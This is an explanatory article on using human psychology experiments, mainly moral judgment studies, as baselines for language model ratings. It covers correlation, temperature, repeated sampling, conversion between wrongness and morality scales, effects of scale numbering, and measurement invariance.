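# Using human psychology experiments as baselines for language model behaviour

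## What is compared when a model is set beside a psychology experiment

A human baseline is a set of human responses, usually from a psychology experiment, against which researchers compare a language model's responses. Some researchers want to know whether a model can predict what people will say. Others ask whether it could replace paid participants, or whether people could accept its moral outlook. Many examples come from moral psychology, because its experiments often consist of a few written sentences and a rating scale, which researchers can give to a model almost unchanged.

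*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported that the moral ratings of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) correlated across 464 scenarios at .95 with people's average ratings. The comparison drew several replies. Interpreting this correlation requires knowing how both the human and the model ratings were produced.

### The human ratings

In a moral judgment experiment, participants read scenarios, which are short written descriptions of an action or situation (also called "vignettes"), and rate each one on a scale, for example from −4 (extremely immoral) through 0 (neutral) to +4 (extremely moral). An item is a scenario together with the response participants are asked to give. One set of 464 scenarios included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car.

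The researcher then averages all the ratings that a group of participants gave to one item. Later studies quote this item mean as the human judgment. It leaves out how far people disagreed, which is measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference between each rating and the item mean. If half the participants rate an act +1 and half rate it +3, the item mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If half rate it 0 and half rate it +4, the item mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 2.

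Dillion and colleagues took their human ratings from five earlier papers, none of which was intended to provide a baseline for language models. Clifford and colleagues (2015) built a standard set of vignettes for research on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into domains such as care and loyalty. Mickelberg and colleagues (2022) compiled statements about behaviour for studies of how people form impressions of others. Effron (2022) studied whether misdeeds seem less unethical when people encounter them repeatedly, Cook and Kuhn (2021) examined how people see employees' off-duty misconduct, and Grizzard and colleagues (2021) looked at how audiences judge fictional characters.

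### The same materials as a prompt

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compare picking a token to rolling a die on which more likely words take up more sides. For a psychology experiment, the prompt contains the scenario, the question and its scale, and often a description of the person or group whose answer the researcher wants. Dillion and colleagues also showed 16 scenarios from the Mickelberg set to GPT-3.5 before they tested it on the other 464.

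A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by a formula that Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, set out for psychologists:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ / T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose a model has to rate a cruel act, each rating is a single token, and only −4, −3 and −2 are possible, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. At temperature 0.5 they are about 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of −4 approaches 100 per cent. A researcher who asks the question 500 times at temperature 1 will get a mean near −3.67 and a standard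 deviation of about 0.54, while one who asks once at temperature 0 will get −4.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as a distribution. Researchers have not settled on one way of doing it. *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of models' ratings of single words, correlates published human norms with the mean of five answers at temperature 1 and also with one answer at temperature 0. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) put each scenario to the model 500 times at temperature 1 when they wanted a spread of answers. Abdurahman and colleagues liken repeated runs to asking one participant the same question over and over. The human standard deviation instead measures differences between people, so the spread of a model's answers is not its counterpart, however many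 runs there are.

### From two columns to one number

The table shows five of the thirty scenarios that Schröder and colleagues took from the 2023 set. They lightly reformatted the scenarios and gave them to new American participants and to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Action in the scenario | Human item mean | Human standard deviation | GPT-4o-mini mean | GPT-4o-mini standard deviation |
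|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing five nieces and nephews for a year because a sister is ill | 3.40 | 1.17 | 3.89 | 0.04 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 1.46 | 3.70 | 0.14 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | 1.71 | −3.80 | 0.17 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | 1.78 | −3.47 | 0.19 |
| Keeping one's wife from leaving home or meeting others | −3.00 | 1.65 | −3.98 | 0.04 |

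Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, summarises the two columns of means in one number. To calculate it, we subtract the average of all the human item means from each human item mean, and do the same for the model. We multiply the two differences for each item and add up the products. We then divide this total by the square root of the product of the sum of squared human differences and the sum of squared model differences. The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. For these five rows *r* is .99, although the model's mean is more extreme in every row, by about one scale point on average.

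Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of .95 over 464 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 ratings. Within the Mickelberg scenarios, the correlation stayed above .93 when they split the human raters by gender and by age group, and they checked whether the model had simply memorised the scenarios. They also examined cases where the ratings differed. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team and GPT-3.5 did not, while GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They suspected that competing intuitions caused both differences.

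Their conclusions were more modest than their title. They called the result "just one anecdote". They thought models were unlikely to replace participants fully, and expected them instead to help refine hypotheses, try out items and check findings after the human data have been collected. They wrote that any one model can act as only a single participant, and that models approximate averages better than variation. They advised researchers to shift their prior beliefs only slightly in response to model data.

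### Four claims

Researchers may use a figure like .95 to support any of four claims: that the model predicts average human ratings, that it can stand in for participants, that it judges by the same considerations as people, or that its values are acceptable. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the other three, and a baseline good enough for one claim may be useless for another.

The claim that a model **predicts average ratings** has the fewest requirements. The item means must be reasonably precise and come from the population the prediction is about, and the model must not be reproducing answers from its training data. For short moral scenarios and mostly Western raters, the evidence is now very strong. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations of .97 to .99 with human morality ratings on 68 items. The models include GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0, Gemma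 3 12B, four sizes of Qwen, four Mistral models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2.5 and OLMo 3.1 32B. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios, half of them newly written. Correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .97 for GPT-5, and the study also tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B.

The same study shows how much the claim depends on what the baseline contains. It also used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey of 32 countries. On these questions, the correlation with each country's average answers was .60 for GPT-4.1 and .50 for Llama-3.3-70B. The results on the American scenarios alone would have led a researcher to expect much higher correlations.

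**Standing in for participants.** In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), Kurt Gray, a co-author of the 2023 paper, went from prediction to replacement by asking whether researchers still need to question people if GPT gives the same answers. Psychologists study more than average answers, however. They also study how people differ and how one answer relates to another, often with scenarios that nobody has rated before. Testing whether a model can replace participants therefore requires a baseline of individual responses and some new scenarios.

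In early tests, models' answers varied much less than people's. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller, which means the standard deviation was roughly 7 to 11 times smaller. Repeated sampling still works poorly with a newer model, GPT-5. Dillion and colleagues found in 2026 that one would have to move 54 per cent of its repeated answers, on average, to reproduce the human distribution for a scenario. When they instead asked GPT-5 to estimate what proportion of people would choose each rating, the figure fell to 27 per cent. This method forecasts a group's answers better, but it does not simulate individual participants. When Llama-3.3-70B was given the age, sex, country, education and other details of real survey respondents,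 its answers correlated at only .28 with theirs.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, raise a difficulty that a closer match with human ratings would not remove. If a model gives a surprising rating to a new scenario, it may have revealed something about people, or it may have responded to something in the prompt that people would ignore. Only human data can tell the researcher which. If the researcher has to collect human data whenever a result is interesting, the model has not replaced human participants. This objection seems right for surprising results, though less damaging for routine ones. Another of their arguments now looks weaker. They held that models process text too well to reproduce people's difficulties in understanding an item. In the 2026 study, GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find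 a scenario correlated at .81 with people's own confusion ratings, against .31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Predicting people's confusion is different from being confused, but the prediction may be enough for trying out items.

A model can make the same moral judgments as people without relying on the same considerations. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, report a result close to this for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. In their scenario, a physician either keeps silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across these four conditions, the models' ratings of the physician's character correlated at .90 to .95 with those of a sample of 125 people. On a six-point scale, people rated the physician's wish to help others about the same whether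 the physician reported the fraud or kept silent (a change of −0.01), but every model rated it higher when the physician reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the physician's hostility toward a colleague 0.66 points higher when the physician reported the fraud, while the models showed no consistent change.

Four conditions are few for a correlation, and motive ratings are outputs too, so these results describe the pattern of answers but do not establish the process that produced them. Even so, a baseline of item means for character alone would have hidden the disagreement. To support the claim about considerations, a baseline needs several related judgments of the same case, or scenarios that change one feature at a time. The 464 scenarios in the 2023 paper differ from one another in dozens of ways. As Dillion and colleagues noted, moral judgments depend on an intentional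 agent, damage and a vulnerable victim, which may be easy for a model to detect. High agreement could therefore come from those few cues.

People may also respond to considerations that are not relevant. Joshua May, a philosopher who wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguishes in UAB Reporter (2026) between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, it is morally relevant that a lie to one's spouse protects a surprise party, but not that the lie is told on a Monday. If participants in an experiment responded to an irrelevant detail, a model that also responded to it would match the baseline better than one that ignored it, but would be less morally competent.

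Agreement with people does not show that a model has acceptable values, because the people may be wrong. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies how people judge, from normative ethics, which asks what makes an act right or wrong. An item's mean rating belongs to descriptive ethics. Concluding "this is wrong" from "participants rated this −3" requires the further premise that the participants are right about such cases, which their ratings cannot establish. Harding and colleagues mention how fast American attitudes on LGBT issues changed in the 2000s. A model that matched a sample from before that change would contradict one that matched a later sample, though each would score well against its own baseline.

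Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar add in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so someone has to aggregate their judgments, and different methods give different results. The aggregate may even contradict itself, as Christian List and Philip Pettit discussed in 2002. For example, three people might agree that Ann was wrong to miss a meeting if and only if she had promised to come and such a promise is binding. The first believes both, the second believes only that she promised, and the third believes only that such a promise is binding. Majorities then hold that she promised, that such a promise is binding, and that she did nothing wrong. Together, these majority views contradict the rule that all three people accept.

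Human data still have some use. If a model approves of something that nearly everyone condemns, there is good reason for alarm. In less extreme cases, Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether the model's verdict falls within the range that reasonable people could defend, whether the model can justify it, and whether the model treats similar cases alike. To answer these questions, a researcher needs to know the range of defensible views and the reasons behind them. Knowing how close the model is to the average human answer is of little help.

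### How common the comparison is

The same authors surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75 per cent), researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard. These standards ranged from crowd workers' annotations to experts' judgments, so not all 52 used ordinary participants. All but one of the 69 papers asked for verdicts on cases. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable without relying on a particular reference answer. Justifications were requested in 33, but none tested whether the justification was really the basis for the verdict. The search ended in July 2025, and the number of papers had been doubling about every 14 months, so the survey misses much of the newer work.

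It is often unclear which claim a dataset could support. Among 45 datasets for testing moral judgment, Clausen and colleagues found eight with no stated theoretical basis and nine more that named a theory without defining it. They could not tell whether the data in three of the 45 were normative or descriptive.

### Where the two sides can fail to match

All four claims assume that the human and model figures are comparable, but five things can make them not comparable. The first is the rating scale. The 2023 comparison put ratings from five papers on a single axis from −4 to +4, and a rating means the same for humans and the model only if the original scales, or the conversion between them, allow it. Second, the scenarios may differ in wording, or the model may have met them in training. Schröder and colleagues dispute that the agreement holds when the scenarios are reworded. Third, the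 participants may be too few, or may come from a different population than the one in the conclusion. Fourth, elicitation (how a response is obtained) may differ, for example if the model is given 16 examples that participants never saw, or a temperature that removes all variation. Fifth, the statistic used to measure agreement can hide differences. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) reports a high correlation alongside clear gaps on 52 of 60 situations for text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o.

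## Converting ratings from one scale to another

Researchers who want to compare ratings from two different scales usually stretch both onto a common range. For a rating *r* on a scale that runs from *a* to *b*, the formula is

z = (r − a) / (b − a)

The lowest possible rating becomes 0, the midpoint 0.5 and the highest 1. To convert the result, z, to another scale that runs from *c* to *d*, the researcher calculates c + (d − c)z. For example, a rating of 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 gives z = 0.67, which is 1.33 on a scale from −4 to +4.

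This linear conversion assumes that the steps on each scale are equally large, so that moving from "not too wrong" to "somewhat wrong" means as much as moving from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong". It also assumes that the ends of the two scales mean the same thing, and that their midpoints do too. Anyone who averages ratings has already assumed equal steps. The assumptions about ends and midpoints are a bigger problem, and they are false for two scales that moral psychologists use.

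### Wrongness and morality

One of these scales runs from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). It is unipolar, meaning it runs from the absence of one quality to a high degree of it. The other, the morality scale, is bipolar because it runs between two opposites, from −4 to +4, through a neutral point.

Higher wrongness means lower morality, so the conversion must reverse the scale. If *x* is the wrongness rating and *y* is the morality rating, mapping wrongness onto the full morality scale gives y = 4 − 2x, while mapping it onto only the immoral half gives y = −x.

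| Wrongness rating | Full-range conversion | Half-range conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not at all wrong | +4, extremely moral | 0, neutral |
| 1, not too wrong | +2 | −1 |
| 2, somewhat wrong | 0, neutral | −2 |
| 3, very wrong | −2 | −3 |
| 4, extremely wrong | −4, extremely immoral | −4, extremely immoral |

The full-range conversion makes no sense at the top of the table, where it rates keeping an old rotary phone as highly moral when it is merely not wrong. The half-range conversion is more sensible for a set of misdeeds, but it can't separate neutral acts from good ones. Keeping the phone and pulling a stranger out of the path of a car would both get 0 for wrongness, although people would presumably rate the phone near 0 and the rescue near +4 on the morality scale.

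The choice of conversion can create or remove a disagreement between a model and people. Suppose a model gives an act −2 for morality and people give it 2 for wrongness. Half-range conversion puts people at −2, which matches the model. Full-range conversion puts them at 0, so the model looks two points too harsh. If people had given the act 3, full-range conversion would put them at −2, matching the model, while half-range conversion would put them at −3 and make the model look one point too lenient.

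The two conversions differ by 4 − x points, which is zero for the worst acts and four for harmless ones. A researcher who used the full range could therefore report that a model judges minor misdeeds too harshly, even though the formula produced the whole pattern.

For scenarios that people rated on the same scale, both conversions give the same correlation with the model's ratings, because Pearson's *r* is unaffected by the size of the units or the position of zero. But the conversion can change the correlation when researchers pool scenarios rated on different scales. Suppose people rate three scenarios 1, 2 and 3 for wrongness, and another three 3, 2 and −2 for morality. A model rates all six for morality, at −1, −2, −3, 3, 2 and −2. Then *r* is 1 with the half-range conversion and .85 with the full-range conversion. Dillion and colleagues reported a pooled correlation of this kind in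 2023.

### Numbers can change the meaning of labels

Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, showed that converting ratings between two scales may not be safe even when both have the same number of points and the same words at each end. In July 1988, interviewers for the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw a ladder with eleven steps, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others.

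Subtracting 5 from each rating turns a 0 to 10 scale into a −5 to 5 scale, so the two scales are equivalent under linear conversion. Yet 34 per cent of people chose one of the bottom six steps on the 0 to 10 scale (0 to 5), and only 13 per cent did so on the −5 to 5 scale (−5 to 0). The mean was 6.4 on the first scale and 7.3 on the second after it was recoded to run from 0 to 10.

When 101 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, the negative numbers also raised their ratings of their parents' success, from 7.04 to 8.13, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative score may not fully explain the effect. In a third experiment, 22 students read how another person had rated their satisfaction with their own health, then guessed how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. On average, they guessed 1.0 visits if the rating was 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 if it was −4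 on the scale from −5 to +5, although both ratings mark the same step.

Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. People take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but failure when it appears next to a −5. Changing the numbers alone had turned a unipolar scale into a bipolar one. The researchers recommended numbering from zero upwards to measure the intensity of one attribute, and from negative to positive for a scale between opposites.

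Later experiments found similar shifts. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) varied the colours and numerical labels on response scales in two web surveys that asked unipolar questions about frequency and bipolar questions about favourability. Answers moved toward the high end when the two ends had different colours, and moved further when one end had negative numbers. The effect of colour disappeared when every point had a verbal label.

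Verbal labels on a rating scale may not stop its numbers from affecting people's answers. Toepoel and Dillman (2008), in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*, asked members of a Dutch panel how satisfied they were with themselves and with people around them. Numbering the points from −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5 changed the answers even when each point had its own label.

Negative numbers on a scale don't always push ratings up by about the same amount, so researchers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed shift. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) found that ratings were lower on a scale with negative numbers. They analysed answers from 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change, on scales from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82 per cent chose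 a step below the midpoint when the numbers ran from −5 to +5, compared with 71 per cent when they ran from 0 to 10. With both scales expressed as 0 to 10, the means were 2.56 and 3.19 respectively.

People may have used the negative numbers to show how serious they thought the problem was. They have similar reasons to stress their disapproval of cruelty or betrayal, so those ratings might behave the same way. But this experiment covered only one topic, so a fixed correction for moral scenarios would need to be tested before it is used.

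### How far a model's scores move

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reports the closest test on current language models. GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash scored the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Political leaning and sentiment are bipolar, while toxicity is unipolar.

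Each model used 16 scales, which combined two formats (any number in the range, or whole numbers only), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two signs (centred on 0, or without negative numbers). Jo and colleagues converted every score to the range from 0 to 1 with the linear formula. They compared the 40 pairs of scales that differed in only one feature, such as −5 to +5 and 0 to 10, both with whole numbers.

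For scales *s* and *t* and a set of *N* texts, they calculated two quantities:

Numerical sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ |z(i, s) − z(i, t)|

Semantic sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[g(z(i, s)) ≠ g(z(i, t))]

z(i, s) is the converted score of text *i* on scale *s*. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance a score moves. The function *g* sorts scores into low (below 1/3), middle (1/3 to 2/3) and high (above 2/3), and the bracketed expression equals 1 if the category changes and 0 otherwise. Semantic sensitivity is therefore the share of texts that change category. For example, a toxicity score that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 changes from low to middle, while one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 stays high.

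| Feature changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Length | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A shift of about 0.10 would be 0.8 points on a scale from −4 to +4. Rounding accounts for some of this. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, and the observed shift between formats with three-point scales was 0.146. But on 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.01 of a shift of 0.078. Random variation in the models' answers may explain some of the rest, since the three open models ran at temperature 1.

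The share of items that changed category depended far more on the task than on the model. It was 8 to 10 per cent for film reviews, 13 to 15 per cent for news sentences and 29 to 40 per cent for comments rated for toxicity, varying with the feature of the scale. For toxicity, sign had the largest effect. When the models could use any number in the range, they put 47 to 52 per cent of comments in the high-toxicity category on scales centred on 0, but 12 to 22 per cent on scales without negative numbers.

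Jo and colleagues think that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" wherever it stood on the scale, although the instructions assigned that meaning to the lowest number. A harmless comment rated 0 on a scale from 0 to 10 has a converted score of 0, but the same rating on a scale from −5 to +5 converts to 0.5, which is in the middle category. The formula works only if the model uses the whole scale, and here the model uses half of it.

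Giving the models a detailed rubric did not make their scores less sensitive to the scale. The rubric, used in half of the runs, listed several aspects of the quality being rated and described the evidence for low and high scores on each. Average sensitivity with and without it differed by no more than 0.007, whichever feature of the scale changed. More reasoning helped only a little. When the three open models moved from their lowest to their highest reasoning level, the average shift in score fell by 0.006 to 0.016, but for Qwen3.8 27B the share of texts that changed category with scale length rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent.

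None of the three tasks involved moral judgment. Wrongness, like toxicity, is unipolar (it runs from none to a lot), so negative numbers are probably a bad idea for a wrongness question. A morality scale from −4 to +4 is more like sentiment, which had the most stable scores of the three. But toxicity was the only unipolar task, so something else about those comments may have made their scores unstable.

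*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on moral questions. In the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B scored six sets of items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each model's scores agreed well across the three scales on MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, but much less on open-ended judgments of quality, such as how good a summary is.

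Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items, 25 from each set, on all three scales. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's *r*, falls if one side's scores are consistently higher. Across all six sets combined, people and models agreed best on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the scale from 0 to 10. This is mildly reassuring about changing the length of a moral scale, but all three scales start at 0, so the result doesn't show what happens when a unipolar scale becomes a bipolar one.

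### Scale length and favourite numbers

A longer scale should allow finer distinctions, but models often leave most of it unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and two sizes of Qwen3 to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most frequent numbers made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 per cent of the questions.

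Confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently than ratings from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Judging confidence is different from judging moral wrongness, so 0 to 20 may not be the best range for moral ratings.

Models' favourite numbers also interfere with conversion. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers stayed clustered near the top. Suppose a model answers 90 out of habit on both scales. Its converted score is 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.75 on the scale from 60 to 100, though its judgment hasn't changed.

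One way to reduce the clustering is to average the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the answer 3, 0.3 to the answer 2 and 0.1 to the answer 4, its most likely answer is 3, but its weighted average is 2.8. Two acts that both get a 3 can then have different scores. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) compared methods on several political science datasets in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. When asked for scores directly, the models gave answers that bunched around arbitrary numbers. Asking the models to compare texts in pairs produced better measurements, and weighting the scores by their probabilities produced better ones still.

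### A comparison on the original scale

No conversion is needed if the model answers on the same scale as the human participants. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) did this with the Moral Foundations Vignettes (Clifford et al., 2015). These 116 scenarios describe violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty, along with some harmless departures from social norms. Models rated each scenario on the original wrongness scale from 0 to 4, with a verbal label for every point. Kirgis could then subtract the human mean for each scenario from the model's rating to get a difference in scale points.

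The study covered 21 models: Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek-V3 and R1; Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; two Llama 3.1 models and Llama 4 Scout; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini; and Grok-2 and Grok-3. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong, with the largest gap for loyalty. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

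A different scale could have completely changed one of these findings. Most models rated the departures from social norms at about 0, lower than people did. Suppose Kirgis had asked for morality ratings from −4 to +4 and the models had answered 0, for neutral. Converting that 0 back to a wrongness rating over the full range gives (4 − 0)/2 = 2. The models would then appear to rate keeping an old phone as somewhat wrong.

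Kirgis kept the scale but calculated ratings differently for different models. For the xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the rating was an average of the three most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. For the other models, it was the average of ten separate answers. Both methods estimate the same quantity if the answers are drawn from those probabilities, but an average of ten answers has some sampling noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.16.

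The weighted average is also slightly biased, because the published formula does not divide by the total probability of the three answers. If the true weighted average is 3 but the three answers have a total probability of only 95 per cent, the formula gives 2.85. Neither problem is likely to explain a consistent difference between loyalty and care, since both kinds of scenario went through the same procedure for any given model, but small differences between companies are more doubtful.

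### What researchers can do

Keeping the original scale, with its numbers and all its labels, should be the default. This has no drawback when the baseline comes from a single experiment, and researchers do not need to choose a conversion. It does not help when a study pools experiments that used different scales, and it does not show whether a rating means the same thing for a person and a model. A model may also use the numbers differently from people, for instance by avoiding some of them.

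Repeating the study on a second scale helps show whether a difference between model and human ratings comes from the scale itself. Jo and colleagues recommend checking the main findings on at least one alternative scale. Running the model again is cheap, but collecting new human ratings is not. For a moral baseline, a researcher might ask for ratings of wrongness from 0 to 4, then ratings of morality from −4 to +4, and check whether the same scenarios stand out. If the model is more lenient than people about disloyalty on both scales, with human ratings for each, the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the difference. A half-point gap that appears on only one scale is weak evidence that the model and people differ.

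If pooling is unavoidable, researchers can test which conversion is right instead of guessing, by having one group of people rate a few scenarios, called anchor items, on both scales. For example, participants in the study by Schröder and colleagues gave copying a classmate's exam answers a mean morality rating of −2.24. The same people should give it a mean wrongness rating of 3.12 if the full-range conversion is right, or 2.24 if the half-range conversion is. With a dozen such scenarios, from trivial to terrible, a researcher could fit the conversion to the data and check whether a straight line is good enough. The fit must use only human ratings, because a conversion that made the model's ratings match people's would remove the gap the study is meant to measure.

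Instructions can also anchor a scale with concrete examples. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice from human coding in which an example of behaviour defines each point of the scale. The rubrics that failed to help in the experiments by Jo and colleagues described kinds of evidence but gave no example for each number, so adding examples could still work. But if the original participants never saw the examples, giving them to the model introduces a new difference between the human and model experiments.

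Standardising removes the units from both sets of ratings. The researcher subtracts each set's average from its ratings and divides the results by that set's standard deviation. Suppose people rate three acts −1, −2 and −3, and a model rates them −3, −3.5 and −4. After standardising, both sets have the same scores, 1.22, 0 and −1.22, although the model rated every act between one and two points more harshly. Pearson's *r* discards the same information. That is acceptable when testing whether the model can predict which acts people will judge worse than others. A study of whether a model is stricter or more lenient than people cannot use standardised scores, because standardising removes the difference in level that the study is meant to measure.

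## Whether a rating means the same thing for a person and a model

A person and a model can give the same rating on the same scale without the rating meaning the same thing. Psychologists meet this problem when they compare people from two countries, and they have a formal way of stating it. They treat answers as signs of a latent trait, a characteristic that nobody can observe directly, such as how much someone values loyalty. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the usual measurement model as

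Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to item *i* and ξ is the respondent's trait level. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when the trait level is zero, the loading λᵢ is how much the expected answer changes when the trait level rises by one unit, and εᵢ is noise. If an item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.5, a respondent with a trait level of 2 will answer 3 on average.

A correlation between item means, such as the .95 from 2023, shows that a model and people put the scenarios in a similar order. It contains no information about loadings, so it can't show whether the same trait connects the answers.

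### Measurement invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance if it relates to the trait in the same way in two groups. Sühr and colleagues use William Meredith's definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers, *y* is a level of the trait and *g* is a group. In words, two respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group. Psychologists usually test weaker forms, each adding a requirement to the form above it.

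| Form | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The overall structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences in the trait within each group, and its links with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The average level of the trait in the two groups |

The reason for the last row follows from the equation. If the average trait levels are μ_M for models and μ_H for people, the gap between their mean answers to item *i* is

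(αᵢ,M − αᵢ,H) + λᵢ,M μ_M − λᵢ,H μ_H

If the intercepts and loadings are equal, the expected difference between model and human ratings on item i reduces to λᵢ(μ_M − μ_H), so any gap reflects a difference in the trait. If the intercepts differ, a one-point gap could appear even if models and people had the same average level of the trait.

If loadings differ between people and models, a person and a model can also get the same total with different trait levels. Suppose a loyalty questionnaire has two items, one about standing by a friend and one about never criticising one's family to strangers, with answers from 0 to 4. All intercepts are 2. For people both loadings are 1, but for models the loading is 1 for the friend item and 0 for the family item. A person with a trait level of 1 answers 3 and 3, and a model with a trait level of 2 answers 4 and 2, so both total 6. A model with the same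 trait level as the person would total 5 and look less loyal.

Sühr and colleagues point out that human groups can fail these tests too, for example when the same words mean different things in two cultures. If a questionnaire fails only at the scalar step, researchers can still make the comparisons in the first two rows of the table, so a failed test is a reason to narrow a claim.

### The argument against giving human tests to models

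Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test developers choose items, estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait (its loading) and check predictions on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so nobody knows whether the loadings apply to it. The trait itself may not apply either, because personality theories describe differences in how people think, feel and behave.

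They also argue that a human-looking score is weak evidence because it is easy to get. Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates a low level of the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers score these items by subtracting the answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to everything therefore gets 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. If there are equally many of each, its average is 3, as it would be for any model that gave the same answer to every item. In one human reference sample, average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model could ignore the questions and still look like a fairly ordinary person.

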